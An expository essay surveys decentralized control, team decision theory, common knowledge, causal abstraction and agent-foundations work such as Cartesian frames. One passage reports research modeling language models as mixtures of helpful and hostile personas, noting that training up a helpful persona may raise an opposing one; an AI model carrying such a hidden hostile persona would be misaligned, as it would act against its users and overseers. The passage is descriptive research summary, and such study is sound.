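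Researchers disagree about where linear rules stop being best. Lu and Li claim to have found the exact boundary. According to their formula, linear rules are always best if σ is at most 1/2, but if σ is 5, they are best only when k is at least about 1.98. Where linear rules are not best, the ratio of X₁ to X₀ under the first controller's best rule keeps moving between two different limits as X₀ grows, so no finite formula made of arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms can describe the rule exactly.

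Lu and Li's boundary conflicts with an earlier claim. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) places k = 1 and σ = 1 in the region where linear rules are best, but Lu and Li's formula puts the boundary at k ≈ 1.57 when σ is 1, which leaves k = 1 on the nonlinear side. In numerical searches, they found a better nonlinear rule for 39 of 192 parameter pairs, all on the side that the formula predicts. The proof only appeared in October 2026, so specialists have had little time to check it.

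It is possible to rewrite the problem so that no action affects what anyone sees. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) does this for a wide class of problems. In Witsenhausen's case, the modeller treats Y as pure noise, unrelated to X₁, and multiplies the cost in each outcome by

$$\exp\!\big(X_1 Y - \tfrac{1}{2} X_1^2\big),$$

which is how much more likely that Y would be under the true value of X₁. Expected costs stay the same. In the graph, the arrow from the first action to the second observation disappears, and Wentworth's simpler assumption holds. But the cost is no longer quadratic, so Radner's result doesn't apply. The modeller has moved the difficulty from the arrows into the payoff.

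### When nothing fixes who decides first

In Witsenhausen's example, one controller acts and then the other observes, so the order is fixed. Varaiya warns that a problem may become ambiguous if each member's observation can depend on the others' decisions. If two people each copy the other's choice of 0 or 1, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) fit their rules. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of choices fits both rules.

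Witsenhausen's 1971 model of decisions made in separate places has neither a clock nor a fixed order. The modeller lists the decision-makers, the possible states of nature, and the information each decision may depend on, which can include other people's decisions. The problem is *solvable* if, for any decision rules and any state of nature, exactly one set of decisions is consistent with them. It is *causal* if, in every case, the decisions can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. That order can vary with the state of nature and with the decisions themselves.

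For example, suppose a supplier phones either the store or head office, depending on which line is free. Whoever answers decides how many jackets to buy, and the other adjusts the price after hearing about the order. Each run has a clear sequence, but that sequence depends on who answers. An acyclic graph would need one version for each sequence, or an extra variable for which line is free, like the schedule variable in the cache example.

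Every causal problem is solvable, because someone can work out the decisions in order, but some solvable problems are not causal. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each see one lamp and choose 0 or 1. Ann's lamp is on exactly when Ben chooses 1 and Cal chooses 0. Ben's is on when Cal chooses 1 and Ann chooses 0, and Cal's is on when Ann chooses 1 and Ben chooses 0. Whatever rules they use to respond to their lamps, exactly one set of choices is consistent. For example, if each chooses 1 when their lamp is on and 0 when it is off, only (0, 0, 0) is consistent. But nobody can choose first, because each person's lamp depends on what the other two choose. A unique solution therefore doesn't guarantee that people can make the decisions one after another.

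### How hard it is to find the best rules

Separating the decisions also makes planning much harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) compares four planning problems with fewer steps than states. In each problem, a planner must determine whether any set of rules earns at least a given expected reward.

| Who decides, and what they see | Complexity |
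|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents whose observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents whose observations together reveal only part of it | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but does not limit time. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no fast general method for planning a team's decisions can exist. They have not proved that P and PSPACE are different.

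The third row is the most surprising. Its problem is among the hardest in NEXP only because each agent has to act on its own observations. If the two agents could pool their observations at every step, they would face the easy problem in the first row.

Part of the reason is the number of possible rules. Suppose an agent gets one of two observations between decisions and has two possible actions. Over five decisions, it needs an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories, which allows about 2 billion different rules. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of rules. A single agent also has many possible rules, but it can replace its history with a belief about the current state and use dynamic programming. That belief isn't enough for a member of a team, because the best action also depends on what the others have seen and will do.

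Bernstein and colleagues prove the result using a puzzle about covering an enormous board with tiles, where only certain tiles may be next to each other. They turn it into a task for two agents, each of which learns the position of one random square and has to name a tile for it. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or if they name tiles for neighboring squares that may not be next to each other. They can be sure of losing no points only if both answer from the same valid covering of the whole board, so finding out whether they can avoid losing points is as hard as finding out whether such a covering exists.

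These results concern the hardest cases and the best possible rules, but simpler situations can be manageable. Bernstein and colleagues cite a workable method for agents who share all their information with a one-step delay. When agents share it only every K steps, the number of states in a known method grows doubly exponentially with K. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that the general problem is NP-hard even if each member decides just once and none affects what the others see, so specialists do not expect a fast method for it.

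Varaiya observed in 1972 that working out a team's best decision rules appeared to take far more computation than planning for a single agent, although some of the literature assumed that decentralization saves effort. Both can be true, because working out the rules is a separate task from carrying them out. For example, the two jacket buyers each do one multiplication, but someone first had to find the number 1/3.

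### What separate parts can know together

Some goals require the parts to act at the same moment, so it matters what they can know about each other. In a well-known puzzle, two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a plan to attack at dawn but won't attack without a confirmation. General B sends one but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, and so on. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) credits Jim Gray with formalizing the problem in 1978 and calls it the first distributed-systems problem proved unsolvable.

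To prove this, suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and consider the last message to arrive before the attack. The sender attacks without knowing whether the message arrived. Because the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. The message is therefore unnecessary, and the same argument removes each earlier one. With no messages left, a general who has heard nothing would have to attack.

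The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1990, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed that common knowledge can be impossible to achieve even if every message arrives, as long as its timing is uncertain. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, explain the result with a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, sent at a time the receiver doesn't know.

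Suppose messages take between one and two seconds, and head office sends the store a new price at time 0. At time 2, head office knows that the store has the price. But if the price arrived at time 2, the store can't rule out that the message took only one second. In that case, head office sent it at time 1 and won't be sure it arrived until time 3. So head office can't be sure until time 3 that the store knows that head office knows. Each further level of knowledge takes another second. If the delivery time were uncertain by only a millisecond, each level would take a millisecond, but there would still be infinitely many levels.

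The general reason is that when a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so everyone's information must change at the instant it becomes common knowledge. If nothing guarantees such an instant, no new fact can ever become common knowledge. The length of the delay doesn't matter. If the message always took exactly two seconds, the price would be common knowledge after two seconds. The price would also become common knowledge if both sides had perfectly synchronized clocks and the message included the time it was sent.

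Gonczarowski and Moses point out that, by this definition, nothing new that people say in a video meeting is ever common knowledge, because the internet connection has small, unpredictable delays. Two people who shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it either, yet people hold meetings and make deals without trouble.

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1998) discusses two ways to resolve this paradox. One is to measure time more coarsely. If each tick lasts a second, a delay of a few milliseconds disappears, and everyone learns the news on the same tick. The modeller's choice of clock then determines whether the parts have common knowledge. This is harmless if nothing depends on a few milliseconds, but it would mislead someone studying the cache example.

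The other is to use a weaker condition that is enough for the task. There are several:

- Everyone learns the fact within a fixed interval, such as one second. This is enough for actions that only need to happen close together.
- Everyone learns it eventually, which is enough if each part only has to act at some point.
- Everyone knows it when their own clock shows a certain time. Two stores can change a price at nine o'clock in this way, even if their clocks differ slightly.
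- Everyone knows it at some cut of the graph that they can't tell apart from the actual state. This version uses only the order of events and doesn't mention time.

In each case, the condition also has to apply to knowledge about the others' knowledge, as it does in the original definition.

Gonczarowski and Moses redefine common knowledge by tying knowledge to events instead of instants. A fact is common knowledge in their sense if the sender knows, when sending a message, that the receiver will know the fact on receiving it, the receiver knows on receiving it that the sender knew this, and so on. Suppose a carrier pigeon always arrives but takes seven or eight hours. The contents of its note are still common knowledge between the sender at dispatch and the receiver at arrival, because in every possible history either both events happen or neither does.

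Their version of the generals' problem shows that this is enough for coordination. Two generals want to attack together at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns whether conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who always arrives within one to two hours. Under the old definition, the good news doesn't become common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But one general can safely prepare when he sends the emissary, and the other when the emissary arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that, for a large family of such games, if any failure carries an infinite penalty, a reliable joint attack is possible exactly when a suitable pair of events exists.

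The new definition resolves the difficulty caused by requiring a single moment, which a computation graph doesn't contain. It doesn't help when messengers can be captured, because sending a message then no longer guarantees that anyone receives it.

### Resources as summaries

Most decisions in a company need much less than common knowledge. In *Distributed Decisions*, a cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happens at station 13 of an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station starts spending 10 cents more per item, the cashier will have to charge about 10 cents more. If the line stops for a day and produces 10,000 fewer items, the company's cashiers together must sell 10,000 fewer. Wentworth proposes that *resources* are roughly the quantities that summarize these distant effects, such as money and numbers of items. His Telephone Theorem is a reason to expect such summaries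 to be short, since little information survives over a long distance.

Suppose the store and the online department share a budget of 100 dollars. If the store spends x, it earns 8√x, and if the online department spends y, it earns 6√y. The best division is 64 dollars for the store and 36 for the online department, but head office would need to know both formulas to work this out. Alternatively, it could announce a charge of 50 cents for every dollar spent. The store then maximizes 8√x − 0.5x and chooses 64, and the online department maximizes 6√y − 0.5y and chooses 36. Neither needs to know anything about the other. Wentworth notes that the weights on different goals in his conditioning argument can be read as prices, so they can play the same role as this charge.

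Economists had long hoped to run large systems this way. Varaiya describes many methods that imitate a competitive market by sending each part little more than prices. He also notes that most require strong convexity conditions, almost all apply only to decisions that don't unfold over time, and none treats uncertainty in an interesting way. Without convexity, prices can fail to produce the best plan. If each department instead earned the square of its spending divided by 100, the best plan would be to give all 100 dollars to one of them. But both would want the whole budget if the charge were below one dollar, and neither would want any if it were above one dollar. At exactly one dollar, each would be equally happy with all or none of the budget, so the charge couldn't determine which of them should spend it.

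Wentworth calls his account "just an intuitive story". He thinks a rigorous version would require that more of a resource is always better and that amounts add up across decisions. The second requirement is more restrictive because some quantities, such as delays, don't always add up the way money spent in two stores does. If a jacket needs cloth from one factory and buttons from another, its delivery date depends on the later of the two, so the useful summary is a maximum instead of a sum. Wentworth argues in another post that summaries of information relevant at a distance can be written as sums over local variables, which would help if that result covers the summaries that decisions use.

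Not every summary is a resource. The walls of a store provide information about concrete that also applies to the walls of a factory, but nobody in the store controls how concrete behaves. Another problem, which a reader pointed out, is that people use up resources, while the Telephone Theorem is about information that survives unchanged. The reader suggested a partial answer, that money leaves the buyer but the seller still has it.

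Wentworth replied that he shared most of the reader's confusions. He thought a resource must be more than a well-preserved summary, and that the missing condition probably involves control or ownership as well as addition. He also had no precise account of how far a summary has to survive. His posts had not established what makes a summary an action rather than an observation. This is hard to decide when both sides help determine the summary, as when a buyer and seller bargain over a price.

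## Studying the parts separately

If one part of a company needs only a few summaries of another, people can study the parts one at a time. Two properties make this easier, and both are called *modularity*. The first, which interventions rely on, is that one mechanism can change without changing the others. The second is a small *interface*, meaning that only a few variables in one part matter to the rest.

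A graph with four nodes can have both properties. A factory runs for H hours and delivers N jackets to a store, C customers want to buy one, and the store sells S jackets. Arrows run from H to N, and from N and C to S:

$$N = 10H, \qquad S = \min(N, C).$$

After 5 hours, with 55 customers, the factory has delivered 50 jackets and the store sells all of them. If the factory buys a machine that makes 12 jackets an hour, deliveries over 5 hours rise to 60 and sales to 55, but the rule for sales stays the same. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of change a *soft intervention* because it replaces one mechanism with another instead of with a fixed value.

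The interface between the factory and the store is N. Once the store manager knows that 60 jackets have arrived, the factory's hours don't help predict sales. The general test for this is *d-separation*, which checks whether the known nodes block every path between two nodes. A known node blocks any path through it, unless two of the path's arrows point into it. In that case, the node blocks the path only if neither it nor anything downstream of it is known.

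Everitt and colleagues use the same test to identify which observations a decision-maker can ignore. In their example, a university predicts new students' grades from their high school and gender. The graph has a path from high school through education to the grade, but no path from gender to the grade, so knowing a student's gender doesn't improve the prediction. For a single decision, the test finds every useless observation that can be identified from the graph alone.

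A system can have either kind of modularity without the other. If the store manager hears about the new machine and starts offering discounts, the rule for sales changes along with the rule for deliveries, even though N is still the only link. If the factory instead makes jackets in 500 styles and customers care about the style, an engineer can still replace the machine without changing the rule for sales, but predicting the store's sales requires 500 numbers.

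### How beliefs become entangled

A narrow interface in the graph can disappear when a modeller describes the whole system at a single time step. Suppose three stores, North, Middle and South, each start with a price of 20 or 25 dollars, chosen by separate coin tosses. North never changes its price. Each day, Middle either keeps its price or copies North's price from the day before, with equal probability, and South does the same with Middle's price.

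After one day, North and South match half the time, because neither's price has had time to reach the other. After two days, they match with probability 5/8. North's price still helps predict South's even when Middle's current price is known. If Middle charges 25 dollars after two days, South charges 25 with probability 0.70 if North also charges 25, but with probability 0.88 if North charges 20. If North charges 20, Middle can't have copied it, so Middle must have charged 25 all along and had two chances to pass that price to South.

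A belief about the three prices therefore needs a table of all 8 combinations. For 30 such stores, the table would have about a billion entries, although each store's rule would still involve only one neighbor. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a sparsely connected system whose variables start out independent. By the third time step, every variable depends on every other, whatever else is known. If someone also observes part of the system, this takes only two steps.

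The arrows are as sparse as before. Anyone who knows Middle's prices at the start and after the first day learns nothing about South's second-day price from North's. The interface is still narrow but extends over several ticks, like the history of the price board that separated the cashier from the street.

Boyen and Koller's remedy is to forget most of the dependence on purpose. They divide the variables into groups and keep a separate belief for each group. At every tick, their program does three things:

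1. It treats the groups as independent and applies the true update rule.
2. It revises the result using the latest observation.
3. It works out a new belief for each group and discards the dependence between groups.

Discarding dependence adds an error at every tick, which could build up until the beliefs are useless. What prevents this is randomness in the system, which makes old differences fade. Let Q(j | i) be the probability of moving from state i to state j. The *mixing rate* is the smallest overlap between the futures of any two states:

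$$\gamma = \min_{i,k} \sum_j \min\big[Q(j \mid i),\, Q(j \mid k)\big].$$

For a switch that flips with probability 0.1, the mixing rate is 0.2. Boyen and Koller prove that each tick shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two beliefs by at least a factor of 1 − γ. If each simplification adds an error of at most ε, the expected total is at most

$$\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

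The guarantee does not apply to the three stores, because North never changes its price, which makes the mixing rate zero. The approximation fails in this case, giving each store an even chance of charging 20 or 25 dollars forever, while Middle and South actually both end up with North's price.

When groups affect one another, the guaranteed rate falls to (γ/r)^q. Here r is the largest number of groups that any group depends on, and q is the largest number that any group influences, counting the group itself in both cases. Suppose each of the three stores also ignores its rule on one day in five and tosses a fresh coin instead. Then γ is at least 0.2, r and q are both 2, and the expected error is at most 100ε.

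The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. For a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in two groups of five, the guaranteed rate was 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound on the error was 25 million times ε. The measured error averaged 0.0007 and didn't grow over 1,000 steps, and the program ran 15 times faster than an exact calculation. For a model of a water purification plant, the program ran about 31 times faster, with an average error of 0.006.

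Splitting the traffic variables along their weakest connections gave an average error of 0.0006 over eight runs, but three groups chosen without regard to the arrows gave 0.13, more than 200 times as much. So the parts can be studied separately only if someone divides the system in the right places, which a list of global states doesn't show.

### Replacing the rest of the world with a prediction

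Boyen and Koller's method still follows every part of the system, but someone interested in a single part would prefer to leave out the others. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the example of a waiter who needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. The paper's method, *influence-based abstraction*, replaces everything outside one agent's local model with a prediction of its effects on that model.

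The modeller first fixes the other agents' policies, which makes those agents part of the environment. Next come the arrows that cross into the local model from outside. The nodes where they start are the *influence sources*, u. The modeller then looks for a set of local variables D, usually including past values, that d-separates the sources from everything else in the agent's local history. Remembering more than D would not improve the prediction of u. The local variable x′ at the receiving end of the arrows then follows

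$$p(x' \mid x, D, a) = \sum_u \Pr(x' \mid x, a, u)\; I(u \mid D),$$

where x is the current local state, a is the agent's action and I(u | D) is the predicted probability of each value of the sources. Only local quantities remain on the left. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that planning with this smaller model gives an exact best response to the other agents, with no loss of reward.

In one of their examples, a rover on Mars drives to a goal, and a satellite can help by computing a route. The satellite's decision depends on its battery, but the rover only needs the probability that a route will arrive at each step, given that none has arrived yet. Because a route never disappears once it has arrived, the rover can replace the whole history with the time of arrival. Over ten steps, only 11 histories are possible, out of the 1,024 that ten yes-or-no values could form.

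Other cases don't compress so well. Suppose two robots search a house for a lost remote control, and both receive a signal as soon as either finds it. To predict where its partner is, a robot has to remember where the remote control has been, where it has itself been, and whether either robot had found the remote control at each step. If the signal goes off while the robot is nowhere near the remote control, its partner must be there, but if the robot is right next to it, the robot learns little about its partner's location. With five rooms and ten steps, there are nearly 10 million possible paths for the robot alone.

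In the worst case, D is the agent's entire local history, so the smaller model isn't small. Oliehoek and colleagues also warn that calculating the prediction can itself be hard, since it may require reasoning about the whole system, which the modeller hoped to avoid. The approach is worthwhile when the prediction is easy to obtain, or when the agent has to plan many times against the same surroundings. It also helps a planner who is choosing policies for all the agents, because many satellite policies have the same effect on the rover, and the planner needs to consider that effect only once.

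### Solving a game in pieces

Influence-based abstraction starts from known policies for the other agents. If those policies are undecided, it helps to know which ones an agent has to take into account. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch worked on this problem in 2003 with *multi-agent influence diagrams*. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) defines these as directed acyclic graphs whose nodes are chance variables, decisions and utilities. Each decision and utility belongs to an agent, and each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its own utilities. The graph becomes an ordinary probabilistic model once every decision has a rule.

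A decision *strategically relies* on another if changing the rule at the other decision can make a rule that was best for the first decision no longer best. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) defines this by comparing two sets of rules that differ at only one decision. The comparison has to ignore responses to situations that never arise under the original rules, because a poor response to such a situation, for example a price that nobody charges, does no harm.

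Suppose a supplier can charge a store 10 or 15 dollars per jacket, and each jacket costs 5 dollars to make. The store sees the price and orders either 4 or 10 jackets. Its best order is 10 jackets at the low price and 4 at the high price, regardless of how the supplier chose the price, so the store's decision doesn't rely on the supplier's. But the supplier's decision relies on the store's, because the supplier's profit depends on how many jackets the store orders. If the store responds in the best way, the supplier earns 50 dollars at the low price and 40 at the high price, so it should charge 10 dollars.

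Koller and Milch found a way to read such relationships from the graph. To test whether the store relies on the supplier, the modeller adds a node for the supplier's pricing rule, with an arrow into the price. The store relies on that rule only if there is an unblocked path from the new node to the store's profit, given the store's order and everything it saw before ordering. Here, the store sees the price before ordering, so the price blocks every such path. If the store had to order before seeing the price, the price would no longer block them.

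The results form a *relevance graph*, in which an arrow from one decision to another means that the second relies on the first. If this graph has no loops, the modeller can start with a decision that relies on no others, find its best rule, and continue along the arrows. In the example, the modeller solves the store's decision before the supplier's, although the supplier acts first. Decisions that form a loop have to be solved together, but the modeller can still treat them as one step in a larger sequence. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) also finds that equilibria are easier to compute when the relevance graph has no loops.

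Solving the parts separately can greatly reduce the number of combinations a modeller has to check. If 20 agents each make one yes-or-no choice without seeing anything first, there are about a million combinations of choices. If the relevance graph splits the agents into ten pairs that the modeller can solve one after another, there are only 40 combinations to check, four for each pair. The referee's game from the discussion of teams can't be split this way, because each player's best reply depends on the other's rule.

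*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains that the graphical test detects every reliance but may also report one that is absent under the actual probabilities and payoffs. A reported reliance means only that some choice of probabilities and payoffs for that graph would produce it. For instance, when the store orders before seeing the price, the test finds that each side relies on the other. But the supplier should charge 15 dollars whether the order is for 4 jackets or 10, so with these payoffs it doesn't need to consider the store's rule.

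### One behavior, many possible parts

So far, the modeller has known what the parts are. Someone who sees only an agent's overall behavior might hope to work backward to its subagents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this is impossible in a model where every agent is a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent gives high probability to the outcomes it tries to bring about, and a group combines the distributions of its members by weighted multiplication:

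$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The weights β_i add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member's *welfare* from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Lee and colleagues call a member a *compositional agent* if its expected welfare under the group's distribution is at least as high as under its own:

$$E_{P}[\log P_i] \ge E_{P_i}[\log P_i].$$

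Suppose two managers are choosing a color for a jacket. One gives blue a probability of 0.8, red 0.199 and green 0.001, and the other has the same numbers with red and green swapped. With equal weights, the pair chooses blue with probability 0.966. Each manager's expected welfare rises from −0.51 to −0.36, so both are compositional agents.

The managers gain because the pair is more decisive than either alone. A member can gain only if the group's distribution has lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty, than its own. This narrow idea of benefit explains why the choice of model matters so much. With only two outcomes, the group's probability always lies between those of two members who disagree, and Lee and colleagues prove that one member can't gain unless the other loses. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. If the group averages the probabilities instead of multiplying them,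 no one can gain without someone else losing.

Another of their theorems is that any agent in this model splits into any number of subagents, all different from one another and from the whole. This is possible because if one subagent exaggerates a preference, another can play it down by the same amount. Suppose a company opens its store with probability 1/2, sells online with probability 1/4 and closes for the day with probability 1/4. Either of the following pairs of subagents, with equal weights, produces exactly this behavior.

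| | Store | Online | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, one member | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Pair 1, other member | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pair 2, one member | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Pair 2, other member | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

An intervention could distinguish the pairs. If the second member of each pair resigned, the company would open its store with probability 2/3 for one pair and 2/5 for the other. But the intervention is possible only if the members are separate mechanisms that someone can remove, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The theorem also doesn't require the subagents to benefit from belonging to the group. Lee and colleagues prove separately that even if a group benefits from joining a larger one, its own subagents can lose.

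Lee and colleagues apply the model to language models, where a subagent might be a helpful persona or a hostile one. If training gives more weight to the helpful persona but barely changes the overall behavior, some opposing persona must usually gain weight too. This result assumes a particular division into personas, which behavior alone doesn't determine, so it can't establish that a given model contains a hostile persona. They also say that their personas need not correspond to identifiable parts of a network.

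### Central and distributed control

Richard Ngo, a co-author, has also asked how independent subagents should be. In a *centralized agent*, the parts serve one set of beliefs and goals, as in standard expected utility theory. In a *distributed agent*, they keep more autonomy and cooperate through shared rules of conduct, such as honesty. Ngo argues that centralized agents are more efficient but distributed ones are more robust, since anyone who deceives or captures a central leader controls the whole agent. He admits that robustness is hard to define formally, because it includes coping with situations nobody predicted.

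One critic suggested that agents with identical goals would coordinate easily without a leader, since they would have no reason to lie. Ngo replied that they might still not trust each other, because an agent that isn't sure another shares its goals would rather keep resources than hand them over. Identical goals are therefore not enough, and the parts may also need some of the shared knowledge that is hard to achieve through unreliable messages.

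Ngo argues against full centralization with an example in which Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, whoever has the greater weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so a tiny bribe could decide the outcome. Ngo prefers procedures that people can safely follow without trusting each other, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose.

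Critics answered that two ideal bargainers would never settle for a procedure if another arrangement were better for both, and that the best arrangements maximize some weighted sum of their utilities. Wentworth uses the same mathematics for distributed decisions. Ngo replied that such an arrangement may not be achievable. If a couple make some decisions separately and can't confer, their choices will sometimes clash. Putting one of them in charge would prevent that, but the other would have to trust that person to keep being fair. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which mergers real agents can carry out. Ngo hopes to combine the strengths of both designs in what he calls *coalitional agency*, which doesn't yet have a formal definition.

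### Causal models without a common one

Parts can also disagree about how the world works. In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) give each agent its own causal model and regard the question of which model is true as badly posed. Two agents can communicate if their models both simplify to the same less detailed model. Information passes between them through that simpler model, and information from a more distant agent passes through the viewpoint of every agent in between.

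The simplification has to be *interventionally consistent*, meaning that intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention. Suppose a store tracks its sales of small and large jackets separately, while head office tracks only the total. If both sizes earn 10 dollars of profit each, head office can correctly predict that 5 extra sales will earn 50 dollars. If large jackets earn 20 dollars instead, 5 extra sales could earn from 50 to 100 dollars, depending on how many are large, so the total is no longer a consistent simplification for predicting profit.

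D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, ask when all the local models fit together. They use *sheaf theory*, a branch of mathematics about combining local pieces of information into a whole. A *global section* gives every agent a piece of causal knowledge such that the two agents on each link agree after simplifying. Each link can work on its own even when nothing satisfies all of them at once. Suppose three offices convert their accounts at fixed rates, from dollars to euros at 0.9, euros to pounds at 0.9, and pounds to dollars at 1.3. An amount converted all the way around comes back about 5 percent larger, so only zero agrees on all three links.

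For a class of networks whose simplifications are mutually consistent, D'Acunto and colleagues give exact conditions for a global section to exist and for repeated exchanges between neighbors to lead to one. They do not assume that the agents know their own causal graphs or have data from interventions. The conditions concern only whether the local models agree, and agents could agree on every link and still all be wrong. A modeller can therefore use these results without accepting that there is no true model of the whole system.

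There is little evidence from applications so far. D'Acunto and colleagues built a trading system with five agents from real returns on industry portfolios at two levels of detail. Their algorithm recovered the links between the agents with high precision, but they had created those links themselves and generated the agents' knowledge from them. The test doesn't establish whether separately developed models, such as those of a real store and its head office, would fit together this way.

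## Frameworks that derive time instead of assuming it

D'Acunto and colleagues put a store's detailed sales figures in one causal model and their total in another. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) also links separate models instead of combining them. Scott Garrabrant wants both levels of detail in one model. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), he argues that causal graphs handle this badly and put some things in the wrong order.

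Directed acyclic graphs have difficulty with variables that are functions of other variables. Let X be the numbers of small and large jackets sold, T the total, and Z head office's estimate of the total, equal to T plus an independent error. X and Z are independent given T, because X adds no information about Z once T is known. T and Z are also independent given X, because X determines T. The graph X → T → Z shows the first independence but not the second. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that no graph can represent both correctly. A graph that showed both would also imply that Z is independent of X and T together, which is false.

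A graph that leaves out an independence can still make correct predictions. But methods that learn arrows from data usually assume that the graph shows every independence in the data, so they can fail when it leaves one out.

The direction of the arrow is also a problem. X determines T, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed figures to the total, but Garrabrant's examples need the opposite order. An agent chooses an action using a rough prediction of its consequences, and the action then produces those consequences in detail. If the prediction is a coarse version of the consequences and comes after them, the graph has a loop from consequences to prediction to choice and back to consequences.

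Newcomb's problem creates a similar tension. A reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave another that visibly contains $1,000. The predictor fills the box before the agent acts, but the agent may want to treat its decision as coming first. Garrabrant suggests that an abstract version of the action comes before the predictor fills the box, and the detailed action comes after.

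In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Daniel Filan asked what detail is missing from a prediction that is always right about such a simple choice. Garrabrant answered that this version of the problem doesn't need abstraction, only an order different from physical time. Abstraction becomes necessary when the agent can also simulate the predictor. Any prediction the agent can inspect must leave something out, because the agent can't contain a full record of its own computation.

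Filan also objected that predictions can be wrong, so they aren't functions of what actually happens. Garrabrant agreed, and said that his real disagreement with causal graphs is about whether variables are real. He thinks a variable is only the information it carries, so if two variables always have the same value, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third depends on.

This is easy to dispute. The price on a store's board may always match the price in the till's memory, but if someone repaints the board, it matters which one the cashier reads. Garrabrant could reply that the model should then include the repainted board as a possibility, so the two prices would not always match. His view therefore requires the modeller to list such interventions in advance.

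### Starting from choices

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, take choice as basic instead of time. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair:

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

Suppose Ann and Ben share a button, and W records only whether anyone presses it. This is Ann's frame:

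| | Ben presses | Ben doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Ann presses | pressed | pressed |
| Ann doesn't press | pressed | not pressed |

Ben's frame is the same with the names swapped. The frame for the pair has one column, because nobody else is involved, and two rows, "pressed" and "not pressed". Ann and Ben have four joint choices, but three of them have the same result, and identical rows count as one option in the theory.

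The two individual frames don't determine the frame for the pair. If Cal can press the button too, Ann's frame still has two different columns, one where somebody else presses and one where nobody else does, and so does Ben's. But Ann and Ben together can no longer guarantee that the button stays unpressed. If W recorded who pressed the button, adding Cal would change the individual frames as well. Whether the individual frames determine the pair's frame therefore depends on how much detail the worlds contain.

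Ann is a *multiplicative* subagent of the pair, because the pair's choice combines hers with Ben's, and Ben is part of her environment. A department can have the same relation to its company. An *additive* subagent has the same environment as the larger agent but fewer options, like a driver who has promised not to take a certain road. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild prove that every subagent in their theory combines these two relations. The larger agent first gives up some options, and its members then share the remaining choice.

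### Time as a loss of control

Cartesian frames have no built-in time, so an option has to be a complete plan. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in Garrabrant's original series, gives an example in which Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe has four plans: write 0, write 1, copy Yosef's first digit or write the opposite. Yosef has eight, because he picks a first digit and one of four ways to respond to Zoe.

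| Yosef's plan | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe writes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then the opposite of Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
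| 1, then the opposite of Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

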